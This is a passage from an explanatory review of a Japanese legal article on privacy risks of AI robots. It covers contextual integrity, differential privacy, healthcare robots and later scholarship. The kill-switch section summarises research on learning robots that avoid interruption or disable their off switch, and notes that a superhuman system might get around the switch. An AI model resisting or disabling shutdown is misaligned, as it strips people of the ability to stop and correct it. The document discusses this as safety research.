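Ishii next proposes technical measures that adapt to a person's choices as they change with the context. She draws on Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, under which information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum later described a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and terms of transmission. A change in any of these can break the norms. At the dinner, the guest lets a friend see her trembling hand and trusts his discretion. When the maker sells the inference, the subject is the same, but the sender, recipient and terms have changed.

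The theory explains why she can object although she hid nothing at the table, but it is harder to turn into software, partly because people use the word "context" for different things. Nissenbaum argued in a chapter of *The Futures of Privacy*, edited by Dartiguepeyrou (2014), that respect for context protects people only if "context" means a social domain such as friendship or health care. If it means a company's business model, the company can define its own practices as appropriate.

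Ishii's wording also combines two ideas that can conflict. Nissenbaum judges whether a flow of information is acceptable by the norms of the setting, while Cavoukian defines privacy as personal control and holds that the individual knows the context best. Ishii's phrase about a person's "dynamic choices" is closer to Cavoukian's view. In the example, the owner may choose to let his robot share everything it hears at dinner, but this would still violate the norms of friendship.

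SmartData, which Ishii cites from a 2013 book by George Tomko, Cavoukian and others, was an attempt to build such a measure. A software agent, rather than a company's database, would hold a person's data together with their instructions. The agent would examine each request and its context, and release only what the person would allow. For example, it might answer a hospital's request in full but refuse an insurer's. Cavoukian (2014), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, promoted the idea as "PbD 2.0".

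Tomko and his colleagues hoped to produce these agents by simulated evolution, a method borrowed from robotics in which programs compete and the better ones are used to create the next generation. If they had succeeded, they would have recreated the problem that worried Ishii, because people would have to trust one learning system, whose reasoning they might not understand, to protect them from another. Language models now make it much easier to build an agent that can interpret an instruction such as "don't tell my insurer". The robot would still have to recognise the guest's agent and obey it before recording anything. And a robot that must distinguish a dinner from a medical visit has to observe the people in the room to do so.

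### Opening the black box

Ishii also asks for a thorough examination of technical answers to the algorithmic black box. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2016 article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues listed in her bibliography, describes one. A company first makes a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which is like putting the rule in a sealed envelope. It can later prove mathematically that it applied this rule to a given case, without revealing the rule or publishing its code. The insurer could prove that it had treated the guest like every other applicant, but the proof would not explain why her tremor counted against her or show that the rule was fair.

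People in a room with a robot usually need simpler information. Schafer and Edwards (2017), in *I Spy, with my Little Sensor*, called for "transparency by design" focused on what robots can sense. People need to know what a robot can hear and see to protect their privacy by lowering their voices or leaving the room. A visible camera would have helped the dinner guest more than an explanation of a neural network, although it would not have told her that the maker looked for signs of disease.

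### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a data analysis can reveal about any one person. Ishii cites the standard textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised analysis M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

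The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. At ε = 0, any one person's data make no difference to the output, so it contains no information about anybody. A larger ε allows more accurate results but weakens privacy.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows how differential privacy works. Suppose a maker wants to know how many owners fell last month. Each robot tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth. On tails it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever happened. It therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The chance of a "yes" is 3/4 if the owner fell and 1/4 if not, a likelihood ratio of 3. A "no" gives the same ratio in the other direction, so the privacy parameter ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

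The maker can still estimate how many owners fell. If a share p of owners fell, the expected share of robots reporting "yes" is 1/4 + p/2. If 300 of 1,000 robots report "yes", the maker estimates that 10% of owners fell, with a standard error of about three percentage points. A "yes" from one robot raises the probability that its owner fell from 10% to only 25%, so the owner can plausibly deny having fallen.

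The protection weakens with repetition. If the robot sends a fresh randomised answer to the same question every day for a week, the likelihood ratio can reach 3⁷, or 2,187, and ε rises to about 7.7. A robot that reports continuously needs a limit on its total ε, and its maker has to decide which questions to drop when the robot reaches that limit.

Differential privacy suits a maker that wants statistics from thousands of homes. It doesn't protect people in a robot's live view of one household, because the robot needs an accurate picture of the table and the people around it. Enough noise to hide the guest would also make the robot bump into her. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent harm from general knowledge. A maker could learn from a perfectly private study that a certain tremor often indicates Parkinson's disease, then apply that finding to the guest. Dwork and Roth give a similar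 example, in which a study linking smoking to cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premium whether or not he took part.

### The kill switch

Ishii wants a kill switch to preserve individual choice if AI surpasses human intelligence. The idea was in the news while she was writing. Her bibliography lists a June 2016 BBC report on *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. It also lists the European Parliament's 2017 report on robotics, which asked designers to build in obvious kill switches.

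Orseau and Armstrong wanted to stop a machine from learning to avoid its off switch. They imagined a robot that earns a reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches it off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Another robot might learn to disable the switch. They showed that some learning methods already ignore the effect of interruptions and that others need only a small change to do so. Because this depends on how the robot learns, a maker cannot achieve it by adding an off switch to the finished product.

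A dependable kill switch would protect choice in a way the other remedies cannot, because a person who can always stop a machine can refuse what it is doing without having to understand or predict it. But it is odd to reserve the switch for superhuman AI. The guest could use one today, and in 2014 Pfeifle, in *The Future of Data Collection and Use*, already described devices "without interfaces and without off buttons". A system more intelligent than its owner is also the most likely to find a way around the switch. In a home, the switch should work without a network connection, so that a lost signal cannot disable it.

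A kill switch can do harm if it stops a care robot that is lifting its owner out of bed, so the robot needs a safe way to finish or hold a movement before it shuts down. Privacy protection also depends on whoever controls the switch. A guest can ask her host to turn the robot off, but he may refuse or forget.

A kill switch, even one that works perfectly, can't delete data that has already left the robot. If the guest notices the camera after an hour and the owner stops the robot, the video may already be on the maker's servers and the inference in the insurer's file, and a model trained on the recordings may retain traces of both. The maker would then have to delete its copies, get the insurer to do the same and perhaps retrain the model. It can do this only if it has tracked where the data went, and it has to plan that tracking before the robot enters the house.

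## How later authors have used the article

As of May 2026, Crossref, the registry in which scholarly publishers record their articles, had counted 47 works citing Ishii's article, about five for each year since it went online. The count doesn't show whether their authors agreed with Ishii, or whether they used her whole comparison or a single sentence. It also leaves out works without a registered reference list, which probably include most theses and some Japanese legal writing.

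### What authors cite it for

Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a specialist in robot law, and the roboticist Yasuhisa Hirata cite Ishii in *Design-Centered HRI Governance for Healthcare Robots*, published in January 2022. They credit her with the point that AI's unpredictability creates new problems for data protection, especially where there is an algorithmic black box. They cite her only as background, in one sentence of a list of earlier work. That sentence links unpredictability with opacity, which Ishii's abstract mentions separately and which need not occur together. For example, a robot that follows simple written rules may still surprise people in a crowded room, even though the reason for every move can be found in its log.

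*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, a survey by computer scientists at Mississippi State University, cites the article on the White House's draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which never became law. The American engineers may have cited a Japanese lawyer on an American bill because the article covers several countries' rules in one place. The survey uses little else from it. According to the survey, the GDPR requires explicit informed consent for the use of data, although Ishii's notes describe two legal grounds that need no consent.

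Neither work criticises Ishii or cites her for privacy by design, her first recommendation. No sustained critique of the article seems to have appeared. Two citations out of 47 are too few to show a pattern, and a lack of criticism does not mean agreement. Anyone who doubts privacy by design can argue with Cavoukian directly, so they have little reason to respond to Ishii.

### Healthcare robots and the cost of collecting less

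Weng and Hirata expect the law to lag behind robots, but they also fear overregulation, citing Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which held back steam-powered vehicles. They want designers to build ethical values into robots, as privacy by design builds privacy into data systems. They also want to redesign the social systems around robots, such as traffic rules for walking machines.

Weng and Hirata ask when a healthcare robot's decisions should fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. They think it should apply if a hospital lets software rank patients for robotic surgery and the software overlooks someone whose condition suddenly worsens. They are less sure about robots such as ROBEAR, an experimental Japanese machine that lifts patients from bed to wheelchair. If an autonomous version injured a patient by lifting her at the wrong moment,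 it would be hard to establish whether the software's decision or the hardware had caused the injury. They call for guidelines on which medical services have significant enough effects for Article 22 to apply, and on how to judge fault and causation.

Article 22 seems a poor fit for the lifting robot. A human reviewer can add a patient whom the software has left off a list, but cannot undo a fall. Liability law and product safety rules are better suited to injuries.

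Their case study tests Ishii's proposals more directly. It concerns a prototype walker with armrests that helps elderly or disabled people stand up. Existing machines of this kind need at least two caregivers, while the prototype needs one, because a learning algorithm decides when to start the motor. To protect privacy, the designers used only pressure and distance sensors. The walker estimates the user's centre of gravity from these readings and passes seven features of it to the algorithm, which distinguishes sitting from sitting while leaning.

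The walker collects little data, but it also recognises few of its user's states. If it mistakes one state for another, it may raise the armrests suddenly and frighten the user or make her fall. An algorithm that recognised more states would be safer but would usually need more data. Ishii expected privacy by design to advance both AI and privacy, whereas Weng and Hirata conclude that designers must balance privacy and care. They report no error rates, so the size of the conflict is unknown. Another pressure sensor might also make the walker safer while revealing much less than a camera.

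For the black box, Weng and Hirata propose a formal model that links the algorithm to each of the robot's sensors and motors. It would show how the robot plans to move and which parts were active when it malfunctioned. This would help an investigator reconstruct a fall, but not work out why the algorithm had misread the user's posture.

Drobnjak, Terzic and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in the Age of Robotics*, go further and recommend deliberately giving up some of a robot's abilities, which they call "negative design". For example, a classroom robot might turn away in bathrooms, stop sensing in marked zones and arrive with face recognition switched off. They do not cite Ishii, but they reach similar conclusions: existing law gives only partial protection, and privacy by design should be combined with technical measures such as federated learning, in which several robots improve a shared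 model without sharing their raw data. Both draw on Cavoukian, so the resemblance does not show that Ishii influenced them. Their classroom example is hypothetical and does not test these measures.

### Experiments on the robot's body

Ishii's comparison of laws cannot show how people respond when a robot asks for their consent. Weng's *Data Protection in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a project from April 2019 to March 2021 that combined legal theory with experiments. The project aimed to understand how a robot's embodiment, or physical presence, affects privacy rules that lawmakers wrote with data in mind.

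According to KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, the team designed a laboratory experiment with three scenarios for NAO, a small humanoid robot. They varied how the robot interacted with people and assessed the effects by subjective and objective criteria. Weng and Hirata later explained that the purpose was to find problems in applying the GDPR's informed consent rules to care robots. The team concluded that a robot's embodiment "will have an influence on current GDPR".

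That conclusion leaves open whether a body makes people agree more readily, understand less or pay closer attention, and each would call for a different rule. To isolate the effect of the body, an experiment would also have to give people the same information through a screen or a loudspeaker.

The survey *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* describes an earlier experiment by Kelly Caine and colleagues (2012), in which a camera, a stationary robot or a mobile robot monitored older adults. More of them guarded their speech or covered the lens when a plain camera monitored them. The survey attributes this to people's unfamiliarity with robots. If that is right, the difference may shrink as robots become common, and a warning on the robot could help in the meantime.

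Weng and Pagallo (2024) have since examined how to make humanoid robots transparent and trustworthy. They note that a robot must collect a lot of data to combine several tasks, so the conflict in the walker is likely to be sharper in a general-purpose humanoid.

### Privacy beyond personal data

Cardiell (2021), in *A Robot Is Watching You*, argues that writing on humanoid robots concentrates on data protection and neglects physical, emotional and social privacy. His main example is a fictional sequel to *Kyllo*, the thermal-imaging case that Ishii also cites. Kyllo buys a humanoid robot called Pandora to help him grow cannabis and gradually tells it his secrets. Cardiell asks whether police who know about the robot could hack it without a warrant. He is equally interested in Pandora's own effect on Kyllo, since it detects his emotions and can influence his thoughts and behaviour.

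Cardiell divides privacy into two groups. The non-physical group covers information, communication, behaviour, and thoughts and feelings. The physical group covers bodily presence, private space and social life, including the freedom to form relationships. He adds reputation as a related interest and expects the list to grow as robots change.

Cardiell does not cite Ishii. His criticism fits the five risks in her abstract, but it fits her sources less well. Her notes cover robots in private spaces, and her bibliography includes William Prosser's 1960 classification of privacy violations, which begins with intrusion on a person's solitude. One of her remedies, a kill switch, also addresses more than data, since it would stop an intruding robot whether or not the robot was recording.

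Other researchers share Ishii's emphasis on data. Lutz and colleagues found that research on social robots had become more empirical but still focused more on data protection than on physical, psychological and social privacy.

Cardiell accepts that his categories overlap. A robot that enters a bedroom usually records it too, so data protection law covers part of the intrusion. That law has much less to regulate in other harms. *Responsible Personalisation* points out that a robot can reveal sensitive information to bystanders through conversation or a spoken reminder. If the companion robot tells its owner at dinner to take his heart pills, his guest learns about his illness even if the robot sends nothing to its maker.

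Thoughts and feelings are probably the hardest part of Cardiell's list to protect by law, because a companion robot must be able to detect its owner's mood to some degree to be good company. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in education, as Drobnjak and colleagues note, but that ban would not protect someone like Kyllo in his own home.

### A parallel thesis from Tsukuba

In the master's thesis that Ishii supervised at Tsukuba, Onishi defines humanoid robots as human-shaped machines with AI that communicate mainly through conversation. The thesis covers the United States, the EU and Japan but leaves out Canada. Onishi proposes letting individuals set the conditions for using their data, adopting privacy by design and by default, and making data handling more foreseeable. Onishi also suggests a response to robots that surpass humans.

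| Problem | Ishii's proposal | Onishi's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot supervise every use of their data | Privacy by design, as soft law | Privacy by design and by default, which Japan should consider making law |
| People want different treatment in different settings | Technology that follows a person's choices as the context changes | Conditions of use that each person sets |
| People cannot tell what a robot will do with data | Technical work on the black box | Better public understanding and social agreement on acceptable uses |
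| Robots surpass humans | A kill switch as the last resort | Possibly treating the robot as an "electronic person" that can be held responsible |

The two differ most over legislation. Onishi's five points for reforming the APPI include a legal duty to let people set conditions on the use of their data, and limits on deceptive practices in areas such as advertising. These are reasonable proposals for a country where privacy by design had no legal force.

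It may also be easier to build a robot that follows conditions people set than one that works out the norms of each situation. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* describes a study of 1,090 German-speaking older adults, who preferred to share their location only in an emergency. A robot could follow that preference as a fairly simple rule. But the rule would do little for the dinner guest, because she has no settings of her own on her host's robot.

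In a thesis, Onishi traces people's concerns mainly to not knowing how others handle their information. Public education would help, but only where the maker can predict the robot's behaviour well enough to explain it. Treating the robot as an electronic person is a weaker idea, because a robot with no money cannot compensate anyone and blaming it could let its maker escape responsibility. Ishii's kill switch could at least stop the harm while it is happening. The thesis also supports privacy by design, but this is not independent evidence for Ishii's view because she supervised it.

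### Ishii's later work

Ishii returned to profiling soon after the article. Chuo University's *ISHII Kaori*, a record of her career and publications up to November 2025, lists a paper on the regulation of profiling from June 2018 and another on the GDPR's profiling rules from June 2019. Her 382-page book on EU data protection law came out in January 2020, and in 2021 she co-edited a commentary on the APPI of more than 1,100 pages. Much of her later work is therefore about binding law, although she recommended in the article that a soft-law approach come first. This later focus is compatible with that recommendation, because privacy by design had become a binding duty in the EU by May 2018.

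Ishii began writing about avatars in 2021, with a paper on privacy and "cybernetic avatars", a term that in Japanese research policy includes robots and on-screen figures that people operate remotely. Papers on impersonation through avatars and on a right to identity followed in December 2022 and December 2023, and one on AI avatars of entertainers in March 2024. With a remotely operated robot, the legal question may be more about who is speaking through the machine than what it will infer. An impersonator can also harm someone without using any secret information, which brings this work closer to Cardiell's broader idea of privacy.

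Ishii published an article on generative AI and the protection of personal information in January 2024. She published another comparative paper in July 2025, on Japan's protection of children's privacy relative to European and American law. SCL, a British technology law society, describes her in a biography as studying how to harmonise technological advances with privacy, which was also the aim of her article on robots.

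Ishii's subjects have changed more clearly than her position. None of the later titles that Chuo University lists indicates that she has moved away from privacy by design or changed her view of the kill switch, but titles cannot establish whether she would still rank her remedies in the same order. Her September 2024 paper on dark patterns, interfaces that manipulate people's choices, is close to the article's concern with design, since a robot's set-up screen could pressure its owner into sharing everything the robot records.
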